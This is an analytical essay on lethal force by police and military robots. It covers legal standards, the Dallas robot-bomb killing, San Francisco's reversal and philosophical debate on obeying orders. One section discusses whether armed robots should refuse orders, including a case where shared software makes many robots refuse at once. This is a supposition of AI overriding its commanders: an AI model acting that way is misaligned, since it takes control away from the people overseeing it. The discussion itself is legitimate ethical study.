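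*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test for police use of force. Police in North Carolina had stopped and injured a diabetic man after he hurried out of a shop where he had gone for orange juice to treat low blood sugar. The Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight, and must allow for the split-second judgements officers often make. Relevant factors include the severity of the crime, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat and whether he is resisting or trying to escape. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court added that judges must also consider what led up to the moment of the threat.

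These tests are looser than Principle 9, because a killing can be reasonable without being unavoidable. Neither Garner nor Graham requires deadly force to be the last resort, so a robot built to follow Graham might fire when Principle 9 would require it to wait. Asaro argues that American rules at every level fall short of the international standard, for example where they permit force simply to make people comply with lawful orders. Asaro concludes that a robot's designer should follow a local rule only if it is stricter than the international one.

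### The standard in war

The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack enemy soldiers because of their status, whatever they are doing. Many of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Forces may attack a civilian only while that person is taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The deaths of enemy soldiers don't count toward that harm. Forces must also take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt.

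A combatant is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") if he clearly shows an intention to surrender or if wounds or sickness have made him helpless. Nobody may attack him unless he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Ordering that there be no survivors is also unlawful.

Combatants who keep to these rules are immune from prosecution for killing. An army that captures an enemy sniper can hold him as a prisoner until the war ends and try him for any war crimes, but it cannot try him for murdering the soldiers he lawfully shot. This immunity applies in wars between states, and rebels in a civil war do not normally have it. Only people can have the immunity, so it may protect the operator of an armed robot but does not apply to the robot itself. An enemy that captures the robot may keep it as war booty.

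The two bodies of law overlap. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in the fighting are "arbitrary". Policing and war therefore differ mainly in what counts as a violation of that right.

| | Policing | War |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for killing | The person's conduct: an imminent threat to life | The person's status as an enemy combatant, or a direct part in the fighting |
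| Target who is asleep | Police may not shoot | Soldiers may attack a combatant |
| Capture | Police must use it if it will end the danger | On the usual view, soldiers need not attempt it |
| Surrender | Removes the ground for shooting once the danger is over | Makes an attack a war crime |
| Bystanders | Police must minimise injury and preserve life | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive for the military advantage |
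| Afterwards | Officers may have to justify each killing | Combatants are immune for lawful killings |

The order in the Hostage case is lawful under Principle 9, because the gunman is about to kill someone, negotiation has failed and no officer has a shot. The order also meets the test in Graham. The law of armed conflict does not apply to an ordinary crime in a city at peace. If the gunman were an enemy soldier in a war, the order would be easier to justify in one respect, because the commander could lawfully have had him killed before he threatened anyone.

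The hostages, however, would lose some protection. In war, an attacker may accept some civilian deaths if they are not excessive. Police have much less room to do so. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, violating their dignity, even if they were likely to die anyway. It had no such objection to shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers. A robot authorised to kill the gunman would therefore not automatically be authorised to kill a hostage to reach him.

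In the Camp case, the law of war allows the commander to order the attack, but under the policing standard it would be thirty murders, because sleeping people threaten nobody and the police would have to surround the camp and arrest them. Whether the attack is legal therefore depends on whether there is a war. Lawyers decide that mainly from the facts, such as how intense the fighting is and how well organised the parties are. A government does not gain the wartime permission to kill by calling its campaign against criminals a war.

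Both standards forbid the shooting in the Surrender case. The commander complains that he has nobody to guard prisoners, but that does not justify killing them. Under Additional Protocol I, a force that cannot take its prisoners to the rear because of unusual conditions of combat must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. The robot could keep the rifles and let the four men walk away.

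### Officer safety when a robot does the shooting

Principle 9 and the American cases allow an officer to kill in self-defence or in defence of others. If a robot replaces the officer, nobody can plead self-defence on its behalf. Its destruction is a loss of property, and Principle 9 does not allow police to shoot people to protect property. Lethal force can then be necessary only if somebody else is in danger.

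This could make a large difference when the police are unsure what they are facing. Suppose a suspect is equally likely to be holding a gun or a telephone. An officer in the doorway who waits to find out may be killed, while a robot that waits risks only damage. Asaro notes that police have shot people who were holding toy guns, in playgrounds and even in the toy section of a Wal-Mart, and a deaf man who failed to follow spoken orders. Asaro uses these examples to argue against letting machines use force, because a machine might be no better than an officer at telling a toy from a gun. But a remotely steered robot would give the human more time to look. An operator who was never in danger would also find it harder to claim the allowance that Graham makes for split-second judgements.

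The Basic Principles offer some support for this. Principle 2 calls for officers to have shields, helmets, bullet-proof vests and armoured transport, so that they have less need to use weapons of any kind. A robot that goes through the door first protects officers in much the same way as a shield, so a police force that has one should presumably be less ready to shoot.

Defenders of armed robots can reply that holding fire may also endanger officers, since someone may then have to go in to make the arrest and could die doing so. Officers have a right to life too, and they count among the "others" whom Principle 9 allows police to defend. This reply is sound where the suspect can already shoot at officers who have no way to withdraw. It is weaker where the police have him surrounded and would be in danger only if they advanced, because they can wait and the threat to them is not yet imminent.

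A robot can also be the only thing protecting other people. If the gunman in the Hostage case turns his rifle on the robot and disables it, he can go on killing, so shooting him to save the robot also defends the hostages. This exception applies only because the hostages are in danger. It would not allow a robot to kill a man who was smashing it with a hammer in an empty car park.

Fear for their own lives sometimes makes officers shoot too early, but critics argue that it also gives them a reason to keep talking rather than force a confrontation, and that a robot removes this reason. In CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, warns that officers who make life-or-death decisions from a distance may not appreciate how serious those decisions are. An operator who sees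 the room only through a camera may also miss things that an officer in the room would notice.

These two effects work against each other, and American police have killed too few people with robots for anyone to measure which is larger. The killing in Dallas shows how much can depend on whether officer safety counts.

### Dallas and Sacramento

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police officers as a rally against police violence was ending in Dallas. He shot twelve officers, killing five, according to WGBH (2016). He then took cover in a building at El Centro College. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a 44-foot hallway separated him from the police negotiators and that investigators later collected 118 shell casings from it. The Washington Times (2016) reported that he told police he had explosives.

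After a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation, police chief David Brown told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire (CNN, *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way*, 2016). The team improvised a plan in 15 or 20 minutes, and Brown approved it. They put plastic explosive on the arm of a remote-controlled bomb disposal robot, drove it to Johnson and detonated the charge, killing him. Brown recalled asking how much explosive the team was using and said his only guidance was not to bring the building down, NDTV reported. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes it as the first time police killed a suspect with a robot.

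Humans made every decision, so the translation from robot to human is simple here. Brown authorised the killing and his officers carried it out.

Brown justified the decision at a news conference by saying that "other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger", WGBH reported. He later said that it "wasn't an ethical dilemma for me", according to DW, which also reported that some civil liberties advocates feared the precedent. New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, told ABC that he approved of using the robot to avoid risking more officers' lives.

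On 31 January 2018 the Dallas County District Attorney's office announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). The decision was not a ruling that the killing was lawful, because a grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence for a criminal trial and need not explain a refusal. Texas prosecutors submit all police shootings to a grand jury.

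Under Garner, the killing looks lawful. Johnson had just killed five officers, was still armed and had shown that he meant to continue. It is less clear that the killing met Principle 9, because he had no hostages and the police had him cornered. If he could still fire down the hallway at officers who had to stay there, or had planted bombs elsewhere, killing him may have been unavoidable. If the officers could have pulled back and kept him contained, Brown's reason amounts to saying that an arrest would have been dangerous, which is a serious consideration but falls short of an imminent threat.

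Outsiders cannot easily tell which it was. The police refused to give the Associated Press and other media the ballistic reports, the surveillance video and the transcripts of the negotiations, citing the ongoing investigation. Asaro's condition of public accountability was therefore hard to meet, even though a human had authorised the killing and said so in public.

A June 2026 standoff in Sacramento is a useful comparison. Sheriff's deputies had tracked a 30-year-old man, who was wanted on parole and had a history of violence, to a house where he stopped answering negotiators. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect*, a drone found him in a dark corner of the garage, apparently unresponsive but gripping a large knife. The deputies feared an ambush. They taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone and flew it to within inches of him, and the magnet pulled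 the knife from his hand. They later found that he was in an altered state of consciousness and had not been lying in wait. A robot dog cleared the debris, a police dog went in and the deputies arrested him. His only reported injury was a minor dog bite.

*Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* (Bindman) reports that the sheriff's office called the disarming a "nationwide first" and describes the man as apparently unconscious. This limits what the case can show, since a magnet would probably not disarm a man who was awake and struggling, and Johnson had a rifle and a long hallway. But an officer who had crept into that garage and seen the knife move might well have fired, and in many American courts the shooting would have been easy to defend. The drone gave the deputies a less extreme means, which Principle 9 requires police to use if it is sufficient. As robots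 become more capable, fewer lethal shots will therefore be "strictly unavoidable".

### San Francisco and later police rules

San Francisco is the best-known case of a city that authorised police to kill with robots and then reversed the decision. A California law required police to list their military-style equipment and get approval for its use. In November 2022 the San Francisco Police Department proposed a policy allowing it to use robots for deadly force when the "risk of loss of life to members of the public or officers is imminent", according to Roth (2022). The draft also required this risk to outweigh "any other force option". Taken literally, that compares a risk with an option, and it is unclear how a commander would have applied it.

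San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November. Government Fleet reports that the board first amended it so that only three senior officers, including the chief, could authorise a killing by robot. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might equip them with explosive charges. In a department statement, Chief William Scott called robots "a last resort option" for episodes of mass violence. The department had a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver an explosive device, according to KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*.

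Such city policies need a second vote, which is usually a formality. On 6 December, after protests and national publicity, five supervisors switched sides and the board banned the practice. ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* reports a vote of eight to three, and KQED names three supervisors who objected to the ban. However, Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) calls the vote unanimous. One supervisor who switched, Gordon Mar, said he did not think that "arming robots and giving them license to kill" would make people safer. A local group that campaigns on policing objected that it did not trust the department with such a weapon, because of the department's record with Black and brown residents.

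That last objection is about the people who would give the orders, so it would apply even if robots never malfunctioned and the policy matched Principle 9 word for word. The supporters assumed that a senior officer's approval would be a sufficient safeguard. Neither side's argument depended on whether a robot is morally different from a rifle.

The board gave its final approval on 13 December, and the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) took effect the next month. It states that robots "will not be used as a deadly force option", but it still allows police to mount a "pan disrupter" on a robot. This is a steel tube that uses a shotgun shell to fire water at a suspicious package. The policy lists barricaded suspects and hostage rescues among the occasions for using explosive breaching tools of this class.

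KQED described the ban as temporary because the board had sent the question back for more debate, but the ban has lasted. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) cites the same policy and reports that officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects, without injuries. It also reports that an officer with an automatic rifle fatally shot a suspect. San Francisco therefore still allows its officers to use lethal force, but not with robots. This resolves the original conflict by making it unlawful to order a robot to kill. In the Hostage case, a San Francisco commander could order a marksman to shoot but could not order the robot in the corridor to do so, even if no marksman had a line of fire.

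New York City's police policy bans officers from arming robots. A council member has proposed a bill to make that ban permanent, but it would not cover drones. A Massachusetts bill pending in July 2026 would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots. According to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, it would still let police use robotic devices in defined circumstances, such as bomb disposal or emergencies with an imminent threat. Courts might read that exception to permit the shot in the Hostage case. Asaro notes that North Dakota's 2015 drone law began as a ban on arming police drones, but legislators amended it to allow "non-lethal" weapons such as tasers and tear gas.

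In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (November 2026), Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that lawmakers and residents across the United States were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This is a slight overstatement, since San Francisco has an ordinance, but there is no general rule. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, an article reposted by Homeland Security Newswire, argues that whether police arm their drones now depends more on manufacturers' commitments than on legislation. Those commitments can change. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, said on a podcast that his company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from putting weapons on its drones. He was talking about military use, but Skydio also sells many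 drones to police forces.

### Does a robot create a duty to capture in war?

Self-defence matters less to the law of war, because a soldier does not need to be in danger to kill an enemy combatant. Replacing the soldier with a robot therefore does not weaken the legal basis for the attack. It does affect which precautions the law requires, because they must be feasible, and feasibility depends partly on the risk to the attacking force. A commander may reasonably refuse to send a patrol under fire to check whether a figure in a trench is a soldier or a farmer. If the commander has an expendable robot, that check may become feasible and therefore required.

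Lawyers disagree about whether a soldier must try to capture enemies whom he could lawfully kill. Additional Protocol I protects people who have surrendered or are helpless, but it does not expressly require soldiers to offer anyone the chance to surrender. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC argued that forces may use no more force against a lawful target than is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. On this view, killing an enemy is unlawful when there is plainly no need for it, as when soldiers could easily capture an unarmed man deep inside territory they control. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who took part in the expert meetings, replied that the ICRC had applied a policing rule to war without any legal basis. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman later defended a limited duty to capture, relying partly on the drafting history of Protocol I.

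The Supreme Court of Israel had already accepted a similar limit in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It held that the army may not kill a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. The ruling concerned civilians, not regular soldiers, so it does not apply to the men in the Camp case.

The ICRC said that forces could hardly be required to take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive, and the Israeli court said that arrest is not required when it would put soldiers in too much danger. An army that can send robots has less claim to these exceptions. So if there is a duty to capture, using robots would extend it to cases where human soldiers would have been free to shoot. If Parks is right, no such duty exists. His view is closer to how armies have traditionally understood the law, and as long as it prevails, a commander who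 prefers killing to capture breaks no rule, even if he has robots to send.

In the Camp case, even the ICRC's approach probably allows the attack. A single robot could wake the thirty soldiers with a loudspeaker and tell them to surrender, but they have rifles, and some would fight or escape in the dark and return to the front within days. The ICRC's approach might not allow the attack if the commander had enough robots to surround the camp before anyone woke and some way to bring back thirty prisoners. That may be realistic if Kyiv has captured more than 250 Russian troops with the help of robots, as it claims.

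## What a legitimate order changes morally

A soldier in the Camp case who attacks the sleeping men breaks no law, but he may still wonder whether he is doing wrong, perhaps because he thinks his country should never have started the war. He would then be asking whether his commander's order makes it permissible to kill people he would otherwise have no right to kill. A commander who sends a robot faces the same question, because a killing that would be wrong for a soldier is still wrong when a machine carries it out.

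Thomas Aquinas thought that public authority changes what a person may intend. In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, he allowed private people to defend themselves with as much force as they need, even if the attacker dies, but not to intend the attacker's death. Officials may intend to kill if they act for the common good. His examples are a soldier fighting the enemy and a judge's officer struggling with robbers. He added that even they sin if they act out of private hatred.

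This would settle the dispute about double effect in the Hostage case, because a police marksman may intend to kill the gunman. A hostage who got hold of a gun would be allowed to fire the same shot, but only with the intention of stopping him.

Aquinas's permission to kill also depends on the target. Weiss (2017) points out that Aquinas allowed the killing only of wrongdoers. Aquinas likewise held that a war could be just only if the enemy deserved attack for some fault. Modern philosophers disagree about what a soldier may do when a proper authority orders him to kill enemies who have done nothing wrong.

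### The case for deferring to an institution

Some philosophers believe that the soldier may obey. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A legitimate institution has made an honest and competent effort to decide whether the killing is justified.
2. The subordinate usually knows less about that than the institution does.
3. If subordinates acted on their private judgement, the institution could not do its work.
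4. Therefore a subordinate may obey even a mistaken order, unless it is plainly wrong.

*Fighting Unjust Wars* (Renzo, 2025) describes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, on which a directive excludes from a subordinate's deliberation any competing reasons that the authority was meant to consider. If a government has weighed the deaths a war will cause, a soldier should not weigh them again when he decides whether to obey. Raz held that a person normally has reason to accept an authority if he will more reliably do what he ought to do by following its directives than by deciding for himself. The exclusion covers only what the authority was meant to consider, and a commander who gives an order at noon cannot have weighed a surrender at one o'clock.

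In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund defends deference with the example of a jailer. A court sentences a man to twenty years for embezzling $1,000, and the jailer can see that anything over five years is indefensible. Estlund thinks the jailer may, and must, keep the man locked up for the full term if the sentence came from a fair trial. The prisoner suffers an injustice, but the jailer does not act wrongly. Estlund extends this reasoning to an executioner who knows the condemned man is innocent, assuming capital punishment can be justified at all, and then to a soldier whose country has gone to war by mistake.

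The argument depends mostly on its premise about the institution. Estlund imagines citizens who vote on whom to jail according to their likes and dislikes. Even if the vote were fair and the accused could vote too, nobody would have tried to find out who was guilty, so the jailer would have no good reason to lock anyone up. Estlund concludes that a state can oblige its soldiers to fight in an unjust war only if it has made an honest mistake, after a process that tends to get such decisions right. He believes such a process requires open public debate, including protest. Nazi Germany had no such debate, so his argument does not excuse the officials who said at Nuremberg that they were only following orders.

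The premise about knowledge matters less. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian, thought that subjects could generally trust a ruler's decision to go to war if the ruler had consulted wise and reliable people. Estlund finds this too optimistic, and the jailer in his example has to obey the court despite knowing better. But in *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund limits his discussion to soldiers who have no significant evidence that their commanders lack. That condition becomes important when the subordinate is a robot.

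Estlund also says that an order is not binding if it is "not even close" to what would be just on the authority's own view of the facts, or if that view is not close to reasonable. An order to give prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three might still bind a soldier, but an order to torture them would not. In the Camp case, the soldier may kill the thirty men if his government reasonably but wrongly believed that their country was about to invade. If the government made up the threat, he probably may not kill them.

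### Liability to be killed

In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), a lecture he later developed into the book *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan denies that an order can make it permissible to kill someone who is not liable to be killed. A person becomes liable by doing something that makes him lose his right not to be attacked, and merely being dangerous is not enough. If a malicious stranger attacks a woman and she fights back, she is a danger to him, but he does not gain a right to hit her. McMahan thinks soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion are in the same position, so an invader who shoots them kills innocent people even if he obeys all the rules of war.

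McMahan argues against Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) made the moral equality of combatants the standard view. Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. He holds political leaders responsible for the war, and soldiers only for how they fight it. He suggests that soldiers are equals because they may have chosen each other as enemies, like boxers, or may have had no choice about fighting, like gladiators. McMahan replies that people whose country has been invaded have hardly agreed to let the invaders kill them. He also points out that few armies execute most of the soldiers who refuse to fight, and that a threat can excuse a killing without making it right.

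Everyone in this dispute can accept the shot in the Hostage case. The gunman has made himself liable to be killed by murdering one hostage and preparing to murder another, so McMahan can justify killing him without the order. A defender of deference can add that the commanding officer has made a competent decision. The order would make a moral difference only if the officer had made an honest mistake, for example if the "gunman" were a hostage whom the real criminal had forced to hold an unloaded rifle.

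In the Camp case the answers depend on why the commander's side is fighting:

| Reason for the war | Walzer | Estlund | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A just cause | The soldier does no wrong | The soldier must obey | The soldier does no wrong if the sleeping men are liable |
| An honest mistake by the government | The soldier does no wrong | The soldier must obey | The soldier does wrong, perhaps with an excuse |
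| A threat that the government invented | The soldier does no wrong | The soldier probably does wrong | The soldier does wrong, perhaps with an excuse |

McMahan accepts that a jailer should not free a prisoner he knows is innocent, but he thinks no institution can make it permissible to kill people who have done no wrong. He also doubts that governments decide on war as carefully as courts decide on guilt. A trial has an impartial procedure and a presumption of innocence, and he knows of no comparable procedure for going to war. He doesn't believe that armies would collapse if soldiers used their own judgement. Groups of Israeli soldiers refused to serve in Lebanon in 1982 and in the occupied territories twenty years later, and McMahan saw no loss in the army's ability to defend the country. These were small groups in a country whose citizens had strong reasons to defend it, so we can't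 infer from them what would happen if refusal were common.

Renzo identifies a seemingly more serious problem with the jailer analogy. A convicted man is himself subject to the court's authority, so he may have some duty to accept its mistakes. The thirty soldiers are not subject to the enemy government's authority and have no duty to die for its errors. Renzo nevertheless thinks a soldier should presume that a legitimate government acting in good faith is right. He may weigh the matter for himself only if he is justified in believing the government has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident of it. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately distinguishes the seriously wrong orders that bind a soldier from those that do not.

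In a 2025 article, Estlund replies that denying orders any moral force also has consequences that are hard to accept. He imagines an invading army of at least a million soldiers, most of whom had no reasonable choice but to fight. Over about three years they kill or severely injure some 450,000 people, at most 0.45 per soldier. At that rate, thirty soldiers asleep in a camp would be expected to kill or badly injure fewer than fourteen people in the whole war, and none of them is an imminent threat while asleep. If only the soldiers' own guilt, or the prevention of greater bloodshed, could justify killing them, the defenders could not attack the camp even in a just war. Estlund thinks many people will find this hard to believe, because the invaded country would have to give up without a fight.

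McMahan can accept part of this result. Estlund quotes him as writing that moral constraints might make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all its just aims. The example also depends on the stipulation that most of the invaders are not responsible for fighting.

Estlund then asks whether a private citizen may also creep into the camp and kill the men. If not, the soldier's orders make the difference. But a country's right to decide how to defend itself might explain why a citizen may not act alone, and this would not show that its orders can also make a mistaken killing permissible. Estlund claims only that it is not obvious that they can't.

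### Superior orders

Courts have to decide the narrower question of whether a subordinate who committed a crime can escape punishment because someone ordered it. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, rejected orders as a defence but let the judges reduce a sentence because of them. Another approach allows the defence unless the order was manifestly unlawful. The Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, said that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a black flag.

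American military courts applied a similar test to Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley said his captain had ordered the killings. The judge instructed the jury that such an order would be no defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was illegal. Calley was convicted, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 1973.

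The states that founded the International Criminal Court in 1998 disagreed about whether obeying orders should be a defence to international crimes. According to Fin-Jasper Langmack, in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, some wanted no such defence, while others, led by the United States, argued that armies need soldiers who obey without much questioning. Article 33 of the court's founding treaty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, is a compromise. Orders are a defence only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey the superior, the subordinate did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

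Shooting men who are surrendering is a war crime, but it is not automatically genocide or a crime against humanity. The court in the Surrender case would therefore have to ask whether the order was obviously illegal. It would be obvious to a human machine-gunner who could see the raised hands, so his defence would fail whatever he believed about his duty to obey.

The result could be different if the gunner were in a bunker and received only coordinates and an order to fire on four enemy soldiers. The order would not look unlawful to him, because he would not know that the men had surrendered. The commander, who watched them on the camera, would not have that excuse. A subordinate can be expected to recognize an obvious crime only if he knows the facts that make it obvious.

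When the defence of superior orders succeeds, it normally excuses the subordinate but does not make the killing right. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, denies that an order can justify an international crime. He argues that an order matters because it may mislead or frighten a subordinate, or because the subordinate may obey by instinct. Courts are often reluctant to accept even fear as an excuse. Ceccaroni (2026) notes the strict approach of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Dražen Erdemović. He had helped to shoot unarmed prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995 and said that he would have been killed if he had refused. In 1997 the tribunal's appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, although it can reduce his sentence.

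The International Criminal Court limited the defence further in its first ruling on superior orders, which concerned a member of the armed group that had controlled Timbuktu in Mali. The judges held that the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist in one. Langmack objects that a soldier ordered to assist may face the same dilemma as one ordered to commit the crime, and may know even less about the crime. Armed robots could make this problem more common, because the technician who loads the weapon and the analyst who supplies the coordinates may both be far from the killing. Under the court's interpretation, neither could plead superior orders if the judges treated them as assistants.

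### Does a robot have the same reasons to defer?

The argument for deference is meant to show that a soldier who follows a mistaken order is not necessarily doing wrong. A robot without moral understanding cannot do wrong in that sense, so it does not need permission to obey. Its designers still need to know whether it will act well if it defers to orders, and the reasons for deference apply differently to machines than to soldiers.

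Replacing soldiers with robots would leave the same government deciding whether to go to war, but it would remove some of that government's best-informed critics. Estlund points out that soldiers often have information and arguments that a country needs to judge a war, and McMahan adds that soldiers who refuse to fight can help end an unjust war sooner. Robots could send back excellent video without ever telling the public that the war was a mistake. The government would therefore lose some of the public debate that, on Estlund's view, entitles it to obedience.

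A robot may also know more than its commander. In the Hostage case, its sensors might show that the rifle is a replica. On Raz's account, the robot would then have less reason to rely on the officer's judgement about the rifle, though not about whether killing is justified. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, Purves and Jenkins similarly distinguish mistakes about the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, from failures of execution, such as reacting too slowly, and from errors of moral judgement. A machine could make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds than a human soldier and still be unable to make moral judgements.

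The robot can usually use its better data without disobeying, by sending the images to the officer, who can then change the order. This is easier for a robot than for a soldier, who can't pass on everything he has seen. If the enemy has jammed the connection, however, the officer can't consider the new facts. By Raz's reasoning, the original order then gives the robot no reason to ignore the new facts.

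The worry that private judgement would undo the institution is greater with robots. Human soldiers who refuse an order usually do so for their own reasons and in small numbers. A thousand robots with the same software might all refuse in the same circumstances because of a single error, leaving their army helpless. But if an error makes them obey an order they should refuse, none of them will hold back. Designers therefore have to consider both failures when deciding whether robots should be able to refuse orders.

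A robot has most difficulty with the exception for plainly wrong orders, because the legal test assumes a person who can be shocked by what he is told to do. Engineers could program a robot to hold fire when it sees raised hands, but they cannot list every order that a decent person would recognise as criminal. Deference is acceptable only if somebody can recognise such orders, so unless the robot can do so reliably, a human who can see the target has to do it.

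A robot also has none of the usual excuses for obeying a criminal order. Erdemović could say he was afraid of being shot, but a robot that fires on prisoners feels no fear. The threat of prison, which gives soldiers a reason to refuse criminal orders, has no effect on it either.

The argument for deference can still apply to the commander. In the Camp case he is also a subordinate, and he may be entitled to rely on his government's honest judgement that the war is just. The same argument applies if he attacks with a remote-controlled robot, because he selects the targets and fires. Skerker and his co-authors argue that the situation is different if he activates an autonomous weapon.

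### Can soldiers give a machine permission to kill them?

Skerker and colleagues begin with the moral equality of combatants, which they explain by a kind of contract. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. Soldiers on each side therefore give up their right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return they may target those enemies. Soldiers don't sign anything, but Skerker and colleagues think their role is best understood this way. Soldiers give up the right only to those enemies, so a civilian who murders an enemy soldier still wrongs him.

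The paper argues that soldiers can give up this right only to someone who can have duties. Such a person must be able to act on reasons, understand other people's rights, and appreciate the value of human life. According to the paper, appreciating that value requires having a life of one's own that one cares about and can lose. An autonomous weapon might follow the rules of war perfectly, but it could not recognize that they differ in kind from rules for matching shirts and ties. An enemy soldier therefore cannot give it permission to target him.

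A commander cannot pass his own permission on to the machine either. The paper compares him to an accountant whose client has let him read her financial records but who may not send them to another firm. Similarly, a commander who could permissibly shoot the thirty soldiers himself would wrong them by sending an autonomous weapon to select and kill them. A rifle or a remotely controlled drone is acceptable because its user does the targeting, even from far away.

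The authors consider an objection. If the weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a tool, and the commander is the one who kills. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can give it permission after all. The authors accept the point about simple weapons, but reply that a sophisticated weapon could follow the rules very well, because it makes few factual and practical mistakes, without being a moral agent.

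This reply shows that a machine could be good at choosing targets without understanding morality. It does not clearly show that the commander is no longer the one targeting the enemy. A pilot who fires a homing missile at an aircraft has still attacked it. An explanation is still needed of why a commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target has handed the act over to someone or something else. The proposed explanation is that the machine's limited agency comes between him and the victims, but opponents can fairly reply that we normally call a thing without moral agency a tool.

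The authors say that soldiers would also be wronged if the enemy sent sociopathic killers against them, since sociopaths cannot appreciate the value of other people's lives. Another awkward consequence of the argument is that if a sociopath and an ordinary sniper fired identical lawful shots at identical targets, only the sociopath's victim would have a complaint, because of a fact about the sniper's mind that neither victim could know.

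Someone who agrees with McMahan will reject the argument. If a soldier is liable to be killed because of what he has done, his liability does not depend on a contract with a particular kind of killer. If he isn't liable, a human may not kill him either. McMahan also rejects the idea that soldiers would rationally agree to let both sides fight, since they would be safer under a rule that made everyone check whether his war was just. Soldiers might similarly prefer to face a machine that never mistakes a surrender for an attack. Skerker and his co-authors would answer that soldiers cannot waive a right in favor of a machine, even if facing one would be safer. They do not expect to convince people who reject the equality of combatants, and say they mainly want to explain why so many people find killing by robots repugnant.

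Their theory does not obviously apply to the Hostage case. They believe residents give up certain rights to the police, such as the right against lawful arrest, but the gunman seems to lose his protection because he is about to murder someone. If so, he cannot complain that the robot has no moral understanding, although the hostages may care a great deal whether it can tell them apart from the gunman.

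The paper also leaves open whether good results, such as fewer civilian deaths, could outweigh the wrong it describes. Even if nothing could outweigh it, a commander who accepted the paper's argument could still attack the camp with a drone he steered and fired himself.

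## How codes of robot ethics treat killing for the state

Several groups have written codes of ethics for engineers who build robots, and some of these codes drop the rule that a robot may never injure a human being. The best-known British code dates from September 2010, when two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to a retreat on robotics.

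*Principles of Robotics*, by Boden, Bryson and colleagues, presents the code's five rules with an official commentary. Rule 1 describes robots as multi-use tools and forbids designing them solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security". Rule 2 makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents, and requires people to design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights "as far as is practicable". The other three rules treat robots as products that must be safe and secure, forbid designs that deceive vulnerable users, and require that anyone can find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

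### Why the drafters replaced Asimov's laws

Boden and colleagues regard Asimov's laws as fictional devices that would not work in practice. A robot cannot know every way a human might come to harm. It also could not understand and obey every order, since even people get confused about what instructions mean. Their main objection is that the laws address robots as if they were people, when any law must apply to the humans who design and use robots.

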